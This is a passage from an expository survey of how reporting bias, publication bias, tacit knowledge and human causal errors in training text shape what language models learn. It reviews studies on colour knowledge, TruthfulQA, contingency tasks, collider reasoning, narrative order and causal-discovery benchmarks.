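A more basic difficulty with applying this result to medicine is that, in the experiment, a reliable source was one that agreed with the rest of the training text. If most of the text about the remedy repeats the anecdotes, the anecdotes are reliable by that test and the trials are not. Trial reports gain credibility only if a model generalises from subjects where careful sources agree with the records and results elsewhere in the corpus.

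It is also unclear how trained models come to prefer some sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' rankings of news sources did not match the number of documents in which each source's name appears alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". The researchers had to use public corpora in place of the models' actual training data, so the result rules out only a simple explanation based on counting.

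Recovery also depends on a prompt or later training that leads the model to give the well-founded answer instead of the typical one. Zečević and colleagues found an example in GPT-3. When they asked which was heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers, it chose the metal. When they presented that answer as what most people say and had the model continue from "but in reality", it answered that the two weigh the same. The new wording changed the setting to one in which writers usually go on to correct a mistake, without adding any information about weights. A mention of a control group changes the prediction about the remedy in a similar way.

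Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't always have the effect it should. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested versions of Gemma and Qwen, open models from Google and Alibaba, on multiple-choice questions with four options. The researchers added a note saying that an independent predictor had chosen a particular option, and varied the predictor's stated accuracy. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so the model should ignore it. If the predictor is right 0% of the time, the model should rule out the option it chose. Both models moved towards the suggested option in both cases, much as Quinn would have done.

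Telling a model to consider its sources first also doesn't help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a set of questions that tests truthfulness. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when the model rated the trustworthiness of the documents it had retrieved before answering again. Later training could teach the habit more thoroughly, but only if the raters know which answers are well founded, since raters who believe the anecdotes would reinforce the 0.74.

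Finally, the corpus has to contain enough reports of interventions. If it held one trial report instead of 20, that report would have a one-in-ten chance of being favourable, with nothing better in the corpus to correct it. With three independent reports, the chance that most were favourable would fall to about 3%. The number of pages is a poor guide to the number of trials, since 20 pages may all describe the same one. If nobody ran a trial or wrote one up, only anecdotes remain, and a model that predicts them perfectly gives "works" a probability of 0.90. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy for language models, sets the standard that a model should decline to answer when its only source is untrustworthy, even if that source contains an answer.

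Second-hand claims can still be useful when there are no trials, because they suggest which experiment to run, and the experiment can then test them. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, use a small pretrained language model to propose interventions. They compare its pretraining to the scientific writing a human experimenter reads before entering the laboratory. They argue that when variables have meaningful names, such as "unemployment rate", the model already favours plausible interventions before any training on the system being studied.

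## What does human writing leave out?

A corpus with no trials of a remedy would still contain people's opinions of it, but many other things are never written down. The cyclist's post, for example, left out what she thought was obvious and what she had never noticed.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 why people leave out the obvious. Speakers cooperate with listeners partly by giving them as much information as they need and no more, a rule Grice called the *maxim of quantity*. Someone who mentions "a man with two legs" makes the listener wonder why the legs matter. Speakers can leave out such facts because their listeners also have bodies and have lived among other people. A model in pretraining learns from text that people wrote for readers with this experience, which the model doesn't have.

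### Murders, breaths and plane crashes

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using Google's phrase counts for about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "blinked" 390,692 times. "Inhaled" is almost six times as common as "exhaled". "Won the race" is more than six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

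They also compared the number of crashes of each kind in the United States in 2006 with the number of times the web text mentions that kind. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web pages also cover other years and countries, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, a model that used the number of mentions to estimate how often crashes happen would estimate that planes crash twice as often as motorcycles.

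Writers leave out things that seem unimportant, even rare ones. A report on a forest fire gives the number of houses destroyed but leaves out the chipmunks, and hardly anyone mentions a scratch on a stranger's arm, however rare such scratches are. Almost nobody states very basic facts either, such as that a person can't grab something out of reach. Gaps like these can lead a program to absurd conclusions. Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

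### The colour of bananas

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested whether language models learn this distortion. They paid crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 basic colours, then divided the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that can be almost any colour, such as shirts. Writers named a colour in about 6% of mentions of the one-colour objects and about 20% of those of the any-colour ones, as Grice's maxim would predict.

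The researchers gave three families of text-only models sentences such as "Most bananas are ___" and checked whether the most probable colour was the one people had rated highest. For one-colour objects, the best model of each family was right between 34% and 43% of the time. No model beat simply picking the colour word that most often came before the object's name in books, which was right 43.9% of the time. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to shape, material and size, and found that larger models did no better. They also found that names can be a source of error. For example, the penguin's most frequent colour in Wikipedia is blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin.

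All these models were small by later standards. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the colour test on several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, with five worked examples in each prompt. The GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates.

| Model | Weights | Correct on one-colour objects |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts alone | | 43.9% |
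| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Across all 521 objects, the correlation between PaLM's answers and human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while the answers' correlation with the word counts fell slightly. The researchers examined ten errors by the largest PaLM and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket.

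Liu and colleagues suggested that larger models may remember longer passages that include an object's colour, or may have learned what a word like "most" implies. In either case, the typical colour appears somewhere in the text. Few people write "yellow banana" in passing, but someone explaining fruit to a child will say that bananas are yellow, and "Most bananas are" is the kind of phrase that introduces such a statement. Reporting bias distorted how often the fact appeared but did not remove it, and a large enough model could find the contexts where it appears.

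Tests on newer models suggest that this holds for much of what people know about objects, but less for the senses and the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,442 words on features such as how exciting each one is, or how much people experience it by smell or with their feet. They checked whether each model's ratings agreed with individual people's less than people's ratings agreed with one another. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for features that didn't involve the senses or movement, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of the sensory and movement comparisons without a shortfall involved GPT-4. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that GPT-4 and Gemini were also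 trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on language alone.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people do. No model's answers had a correlation above 0.37 with the human pattern, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. But when the researchers asked for direct ratings of how strongly words relate to things like emotion or touch, the best model reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people. The newest models have therefore learned much of this information, but they don't use it as people do unless they are asked for it.

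### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Frequencies matter more when a model has to judge which of two possible events is more likely. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models that had only been pretrained on text, using pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. They counted a model as correct if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability.

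In one set of sentence pairs, most of the implausible sentences described something impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". The models were right 96% of the time on average, and people 100%. In the other set, the implausible sentences described something that was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", since a nanny is more likely to tutor a boy. The models were right 78% of the time on this set and people 95%, while guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was therefore 18 percentage points lower on the second set for the models on average, 13 points lower for the largest model, and 5 points lower for people.

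Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias is one cause. Almost nobody writes about laptops buying people, so impossible events are fairly easy to tell from possible ones in text. But people do write about unlikely events, such as a boy teaching his nanny, because they make good stories, so these events are more common in text than in life. Four of the five models gave a higher probability to a tour guide chasing a lion than to the lion chasing the guide, although the unusual spelling "tour-guide" may partly explain this.

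The test may underestimate what the models had learned, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues more generally that a model's word probabilities match the probabilities of events only if the text describes events without bias. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the models' internal activations. They used sets of sentences about, for example, chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference in activations between the paired sentences, which gave a direction along which they could place new sentences. In models with at least two billion weights, these directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better, so the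 models had learned more about what is likely than their sentence probabilities showed.

### Experiments that nobody published

Reporting bias also affects science, where the omitted events are often failures. *Publication bias* is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish studies that find an effect and leave out those that don't. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the US drug regulator's records of 74 trials with what later appeared in journals. The regulator judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive.

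This undermines the reasoning about the herbal remedy, which assumed that the reports were a fair sample of the trials. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of a useless remedy and 10 find an effect by luck or error. If journals print all 10 and only 10 of the other 90, the corpus contains 20 honest reports, half of them favourable. With the earlier error rates, a favourable report is 8 times as likely if the remedy works, and an unfavourable one is 2/9 times as likely. Ten of each give a combined ratio of (8 × 2/9)¹⁰, or about 315. A reader who overlooked the 80 unpublished trials would conclude that the remedy was 315 times as likely to work as to be useless.

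Chemists have shown that unpublished failures can be useful. Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, collected unsuccessful attempts to grow a family of crystals from their laboratory's old notebooks. They trained a program on both the failures and the successes, then used it to choose conditions for ingredients nobody had tried. Its choices produced crystals 89% of the time, against 78% for choices based on chemists' intuition. Because the comparison was with chemists, it doesn't show how much the failures alone contributed. But a program trained only on successes has no data on which conditions fail.

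Habit also limits the published record. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) found that 17% of the amines, one type of ingredient used in a group of similar crystals, accounted for 79% of the reported compounds. They then ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions, and popular amines worked no better than rarely used ones. Models trained on a small set of random experiments predicted results better than models trained on a larger set that chemists had chosen.

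The models in these two studies learned from reaction records, not prose, and none of them was a language model. The studies are evidence that the missing data matter for prediction, and a model trained on chemistry papers lacks the same data. The studies don't measure how much this harms a language model, which might make up for some of the gap with general chemical knowledge.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

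Some knowledge would stay unwritten even if people tried to record everything. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people have but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a friend's face without being able to say how.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi used the example of a cyclist keeping her balance. A bicycle leaning at an angle θ and travelling at speed v stays balanced if it follows a curve of radius r = v²/(g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres. Most cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it would not enable anyone to ride, because a rider has no time to calculate and the rule doesn't describe the movements that produce the curve.

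Tacit knowledge often concerns force, timing or the feel of a fault. A mechanic knows how hard to turn a bolt before the thread strips, a cook knows when to take caramel off the heat, and a technician can feel that a bearing is wearing out. People have written down parts of these skills, usually as instrument measurements such as the bolt's torque or the caramel's temperature. Descriptions without measurements convey less of the skill. A manual may explain that a worn bearing feels gritty, and a model can repeat this correctly, but someone has to feel the wheel turn to judge whether a particular bearing is gritty. A robot with force sensors could also learn to make that judgement from practice.

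Skilled people also leave out things they could say, because they don't know that these things matter. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded using written sources alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. One of the electrical leads had to be short, and some builders got this right by copying a working laser before anyone knew that the length mattered.

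### What readers can work out

Much of what people leave out can still be inferred from what they write. Gordon and Van Durme give several examples. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day. Hardly anyone writes that people breathe, but writing about drowning, choking and high mountains makes sense only if they do.

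Studies of people born blind help show which unwritten facts can be inferred. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people estimated how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave higher numbers for objects whose colours serve their purpose, such as a book of fairy tales, than for objects such as painkillers. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave similar answers. Someone who knows what a storybook is for can work out that it is colourful without having seen one.

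Facts that don't follow from a purpose are harder to infer. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of objects whose colour has no function. Researchers disagree about the colours of animals. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that blind people cannot learn them from what sighted people say.

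Readers can also draw wrong conclusions from what the literature omits. A model might reasonably guess that chemists avoid certain amines because those amines don't work, but the random experiments showed that they work just as well. A reaction may be missing from the literature because it failed repeatedly or because nobody tried it. Telling these apart requires records of what people attempted, such as trial registers in medicine and laboratory notebooks in chemistry.

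Another way to fill the gaps is to ask people for what they leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found the same omissions in image captions. It estimated that in a collection of about two billion captions, only 0.1% describe where one thing is relative to another and only 0.1% mention that something is absent, since people rarely caption a photograph of a cat "there are no parrots". Models trained on these captions scored below chance on questions about absence, and making them larger barely helped. The researchers then had people caption 100 photographs. Under standard instructions, two of the captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for such details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

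This works for things that people notice and have words for. If someone asked the cyclist to describe in full how she turns right, she would write a longer post, but it would probably still leave out the push to the left.

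## What does human writing get wrong about causes, and do models repeat it?

The cyclist's post left out the push to the left and also named the wrong cause, telling beginners to turn the bars to the right. A model can sometimes infer what writers omit, but in its training text, a mistake that most writers share looks like a well-established fact.

Popular misconceptions are the simplest case. Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and most of them are repeating what someone told them.

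The *post hoc fallacy*, from the Latin for "after this, therefore because of this", is the mistake of taking the order of two events as proof that the first caused the second. Most colds clear up within ten days or so. Someone who takes a herbal remedy on day four and feels better on day seven may well write that it worked. If 80 people took a useless remedy, 72 of them could write favourable anecdotes about it.

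Histories can make events look inevitable. After a bank fails, a journalist searches its past and finds warnings, such as reckless loans or an auditor who resigned. Told in order, these warnings seem to lead straight to the collapse. Journalists rarely write about banks that made similar loans and survived, so readers can't see how often such warnings are followed by a collapse.

Writers also give too much credit to the most visible actor. When crime falls in a city, newspapers may credit the mayor, even if it fell just as much in cities with other mayors. An ageing population might explain more of the fall, but it is less interesting to read about.

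Researchers can test models for misconceptions and the post hoc fallacy fairly easily, because they can write questions with known answers. The other two errors are harder to test, since nobody can rerun a failed bank's final year to see whether it could have survived.

### Imitative falsehoods

A language model can give a false answer because it learned its training text poorly, or because it accurately learned false claims in that text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) illustrated the first kind of error in *TruthfulQA* with a multiplication problem. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. The model hadn't learned to multiply, and better training could fix that. They called the second kind an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is highly probable in the training text. If web pages often say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that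 predicts those pages better will repeat this false claim more reliably.

To measure this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. They tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted. All the models in the main experiment had learned by imitating text.

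The best result came from the largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access did so for 94% of a sample of 250. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt made GPT-3 more or less truthful but hardly changed the share of answers that were both true and informative, so the extra true answers were mostly uninformative.

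Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you will have seven years of bad luck.

This trend could have been an artefact, since the researchers had picked questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong. But it also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a family of models they hadn't used to pick questions. When they changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they usually do. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference, so the errors depended mostly on the misconceptions rather than the wording.

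Lin and colleagues expected that fine-tuning for truthfulness would help more than size alone, and later scores are consistent with this. A public leaderboard, Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA*, lists May 2026 scores of 81.88 for Qwen3-235B, 79.68 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 73.41 for Qwen3-32B. The developers of all three added reinforcement learning after pretraining. The larger Qwen3 now beats the smaller one by about eight points. Developers score the test in several ways, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the 58% and 94% from 2021. The questions have also been public for five years, and some models may have been trained on them and their answers.

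Later training can correct a model's false belief about knuckle cracking because raters can look up the published correction. Mistakes that raters share are harder to remove. For example, a rater who rides a bicycle may well prefer cyclists' wrong explanation of how they turn.

### Seeing a cause where there is none

A model might learn particular false beliefs from text, and it might learn the habits of thought that produce them. Psychologists use a *contingency task* to test people for one such habit. Participants see a series of patients, learn whether each took a drug and whether each recovered, and then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. In the key version, the drug makes no difference. For example, 40 of the 100 patients who took it recover, and so do 40 of the 100 who didn't. The expected answer is 0, but people often give a higher one, an error psychologists call a *causal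 illusion*.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted the task to text in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* An algorithm generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which treatment and recovery were unrelated. Some treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and some came from alternative medicine. Others had a placeholder name ("Medicine Y") or an invented one, such as Glimber medicine for Drizzlemorn disorder. Three chat models, trained on human ratings as well as text, played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment in each list ten times.

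| Model | Average rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.74 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.54 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.07 | 20.5% |

The prompt defined 50 as "quite effective". Invented and unnamed treatments got ratings at least as high as real ones, so the models were not just repeating what people write about paracetamol. Their ratings may still reflect a general expectation that medicines work.

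Carro and colleagues concluded that their results support the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding it. The experiment is too weak to establish this. They didn't have the models reason step by step or give human participants the same version, and they acknowledged that models may avoid the ends of a scale. A list of 20 patients is also poor evidence against a drug as well tested as paracetamol.

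An earlier paper with the same title, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), used prompts that required a number with no explanation. A model that answers this way cannot write down the four counts it needs to compare.

The 2024 paper also included a test closer to everyday writing, in which the same three models received 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations and wrote a news headline for each. One result was "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast". In the role of a journalist, GPT-4o-Mini presented the correlation as a cause, whether or not it added a "might", in 35.4% of headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. An earlier study found a rate of 22% in press releases written by people. Headlines like these are common in text, so this is the task where imitation is the most natural explanation. As the researchers point out, people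 acquire causal illusions mostly through experience, so text may contain fewer traces of them.

Another task tested whether the models notice the order of events. Each prompt stated a superstition, such as that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, then added two testimonies that undermined it. In one, the bad luck came before the mirror broke, and in the other, the bad luck had a more plausible cause. The researchers asked how likely each outcome was, given its supposed cause. On average across the superstitions, GPT-4o-Mini answered 57 out of 100, Claude 27 and Gemini 14. These ratings are hard to interpret because outcomes such as bad luck also occur without the supposed cause.

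Carro and colleagues describe better evidence of the post hoc fallacy, an experiment in which Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic text about events, including which came first. The models then tended to treat an earlier event as the cause of a later one.

### Two causes of one effect

People also make characteristic mistakes when an effect has two possible causes. Suppose a lawn is wet in the morning if it rained or if the sprinkler ran, and each happens independently on 30% of nights. Before anyone looks at the lawn, learning that the sprinkler ran leaves the chance of rain at 30%. If the lawn is wet, the chance of rain rises to 0.30/0.51, or about 59%. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance drops back to 30%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. Statisticians call this drop *explaining away*. They call the arrangement a *collider* because,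 in a causal diagram, the arrows from the two causes meet at the effect.

When two independent causes can produce the same effect, people tend to treat one cause as a sign of the other even before they know whether the effect occurred, as if a running sprinkler were evidence of rain. They also explain away too little. If they know the grass is wet and then learn the sprinkler was on, they don't lower their estimate of the chance of rain enough.

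*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 11 questions about colliders that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The question is how likely it is that a highly urbanised society with high mobility has low interest in religion.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did, meaning that learning one cause was present lowered their estimate of the other by more. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly raised their estimate instead. They also violated the independence of the two causes more than the students did. The researchers then fitted a simple causal model to each set of answers. Its correlation with the answers was about 0.89 for Claude, 0.88 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for the students, 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.67 for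 Gemini Pro. By this measure, Claude and GPT-4o reasoned more consistently than the students, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro less consistently.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), a follow-up with more than 20 models, found that most of them no longer showed either human error. Explaining away can be measured by how much more likely one cause of an observed effect seems when the other cause is absent than when it is present. In the lawn example the correct difference is 0.7, because the probability that it rained is 1 if the sprinkler was off and 0.3 if it was on. The difference was about 0.1 for the students and much larger for most of the models. The stories in the experiment gave no frequencies, so there was no single correct number, but the models' answers had the right pattern more often than the students' did.

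The researchers also replaced meaningful terms such as "urbanisation" with random strings, and added irrelevant sentences to some prompts. The irrelevant sentences weakened explaining away in many models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gave nearly the same pattern of answers in every condition.

The students left room for causes that the story didn't mention, whereas most models treated the stated causes as nearly the whole explanation. The students' approach was more cautious and perhaps better. The models' assumption helps with a puzzle about two causes, but a real city may have high social mobility because of a new university that nobody mentioned. The prompts didn't specify whether to consider such causes, so neither reading is wrong. A related assumption, that either cause alone is enough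 to produce the effect, can mislead a model when it runs its own experiments.

### When a story begins with the effect

Writers usually tell events in the order they happened, so in most stories the cause comes before the effect. A model could use this as a shortcut and assume that whatever is mentioned first is the cause.

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this with stories about chains of up to 20 events. In one chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The forward version told the events in that order. The reverse version began by saying that the wine tasting had made the fundraiser possible, then said that the exhibition had led to the wine tasting. Both versions stated every cause explicitly. Graduate students who read samples of the stories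 reconstructed the whole chain correctly about 98% of the time.

GPT-4o answered questions such as "Did A cause B?" almost perfectly for forward stories but did much worse on reverse stories, especially those with longer chains. Asking it to think step by step or showing it worked examples didn't solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 showed the same weakness.

Yamin and colleagues found a second shortcut, answering from general knowledge and ignoring the story. They built chains from causal claims collected from the web and divided the questions by whether GPT-4o classified the claimed effect as typical. For example, it did not classify higher prices as a typical effect of streambank erosion. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on stories the team assembled from real sentences.

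| How GPT-4o answered | Typical effect | Untypical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| By first putting all the events in causal order | 97.9% | 93.2% |

On untypical effects, the model's direct answers were barely better than chance. The last row shows that accuracy improved when the model first wrote out the whole chain and a program then read the answer off it. This also removed most of the gap between forward and reverse stories. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the model its own chain together with the original reverse story and asked again. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the chain forces the model to work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again brings back the shortcut.

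The fix is less impressive than the table suggests. In the experiments with web claims, the prompt listed the events and told the model to arrange all of them in a single chain, so the model could no longer make the mistake of answering that erosion has nothing to do with prices. It only had to sort the events, and outside these experiments nobody supplies a list of events that all belong to one chain.

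GPT-5 Thinking, a newer model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, needed less help. It did equally well on forward and reverse stories, and far better than GPT-4o on stories that conflicted with general knowledge.

### Absorbed bias or weak reasoning?

Models may make these errors because they absorb human biases from text, or because they are poor at reasoning about causes for reasons unrelated to what people write. An absorbed bias should resemble a human one, and it may get stronger as a model learns its corpus better. Errors from weak reasoning should appear even in problems with meaningless content, get worse as the problems get larger, and decrease when the model has more room to work through them.

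The 2021 results on misconceptions fit absorption, because the errors were human ones and increased with model size. The results on untypical stories partly fit it too, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on them than the smaller Llama models. Yamin and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger models had more training data and so more general knowledge to rely on.

The clearest evidence that models reason poorly about causes comes from a test they couldn't answer using beliefs learned from human text. *CausalLink* (Feng and Rudzicz, 2025) put models in a simulated world of geometric shapes, where one shape's movement could cause another's. The models could move a shape or hold it still and watch what happened before answering questions such as whether the square made the circle move. GPT-4o answered 90.4% of the questions correctly with two or three shapes, but did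 worse than chance with more than six.

The most common error, which made up 42.6% of the failures among the three best models, involved chains. If the triangle moved the square and the square moved the circle, a model would hold the triangle still, see everything stop, and conclude that only the triangle mattered. In at least two-thirds of the failures that Feng and Rudzicz could classify, the model denied a real cause, which is the opposite of a causal illusion. The models often stated the right principle, such as the need to isolate each effect, but didn't follow it. Spelling out the steps in the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 84.3% to 97.6%, whereas simply telling it to think step by step raised it only to 85.5%.

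The collider results are evidence against simple copying, because most of the newer models had learned from human text and still didn't make the human errors. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that a model learns quick answers from text, such as "the first event is the cause" or "medicines work", and gives them unless it reasons its way to different ones. This would explain why models take shortcuts when they must answer with only a number or when a story is long, and why a model with more training in reasoning isn't misled by reverse order. The explanation is still a conjecture, because GPT-5 Thinking differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning.

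Carro and colleagues propose varying how well the drug works in the contingency task, which could separate the two causes of error. A model that had only absorbed the belief that medicines work would rate every drug too highly, but would still rate one that doubles the recovery rate above one that does nothing. A model that couldn't compare the groups would give both drugs about the same rating.

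The most direct test for the order of events would be to train two small models on the same stories, one with causes always told first and the other with effects told first in half of them. If only the first model fails on reverse stories, the error comes from the text. With large models, researchers could give the same tests to copies saved before and after reinforcement learning, such as those the *K2-Horizon* team released. An error that is present after pretraining but disappears when the model learns to reason would fit the combined explanation. If the error remains, the raters or scoring programs may share it.

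## Do language models hold a model of how the world works, or a stock of statements about it?

When a language model gives a wrong answer about causes, the error may come from its training text or from weak reasoning. A correct answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have stored it as a sentence or worked it out from how things affect one another.

Cooking beans on a mountain shows the difference between a model of the world and a stock of statements about it. Air pressure falls with height, water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, and beans soften more slowly in cooler water. Cookbooks give the result, that beans take longer at altitude. If an engineer seals a hut on the summit and pumps in air until the pressure matches that at sea level, the beans will cook in the normal time, although the hut is as high as before. A person who remembers only the cookbook's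 sentence will expect them to take longer. Someone who knows the three mechanisms separately can replace the first with the pump and keep the other two. The operation do(X = x) changes a structural causal model in the same way, replacing the equation for X and keeping the others.

A system holds a causal model of some part of the world if it can combine mechanisms it learned separately to predict the effect of a new intervention. A stock of statements is enough to answer familiar questions. A system can have a causal model of kitchens but only a stock of statements about central banks, so the answer may differ by subject.

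### Naming the cause

Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) ran an early and much-cited set of tests on language models. The tests covered causal discovery, counterfactual questions and the causes of events, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In the simplest discovery task, a model gets the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and has to choose which one causes the other. A conventional algorithm would use measurements of the two variables, but the language model has only their names. Success therefore shows that the model learned what people have written about altitude, which the original causal-parrot tests also tried to establish.

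Names are much less helpful for a whole network of variables. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) had a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 list every direct causal link in several standard networks, given only the variables' names. On a small textbook network about lung disease, half of the links it proposed were real, and it found 63% of the real ones. On a large medical network called munin1, only 3% of the links it proposed were real, and it found 26% of the real ones. Part of the drop occurs because a large network has many more pairs of variables to link by mistake.

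### Problems with invented variables

To rule out recall, researchers write problems about variables that nobody has written about. *Corr2Cause*, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, uses letters as variables. Each problem lists which variables in a closed system are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim. The claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal diagram that fits the list.

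Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other. The only diagram that fits has C as a common effect of A and B, like the wet lawn, so "A causes C" is valid. If instead all three are correlated with one another, but A and C become independent once B is known, then A could cause B and B cause C, C could cause B and B cause A, or B could cause both A and C. Here "A causes C" is invalid because it holds only in the first of these three diagrams.

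Models have improved greatly at this. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. A model scores high only if it accepts most of the valid claims and few of the invalid ones.

| System | F1 on Corr2Cause |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 |
| GLM-5.1 with a search program | 93.2 |

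All the scores but the last come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025). DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were trained to reason at length before answering. The prompts also specified the method, a standard algorithm that removes the links between independent variables, finds the common effects, works out the direction of the other links where possible, and then checks the claim. Giving each step its own prompt raised o3-mini's score by more than 17 points. The last score comes from *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), in which GLM-5.1 proposes possible diagrams and answers yes-or-no questions about interventions, while a separate program chooses the questions and tracks which diagram fits best. These scores show that models can carry out a known procedure, especially with help in keeping the steps apart.

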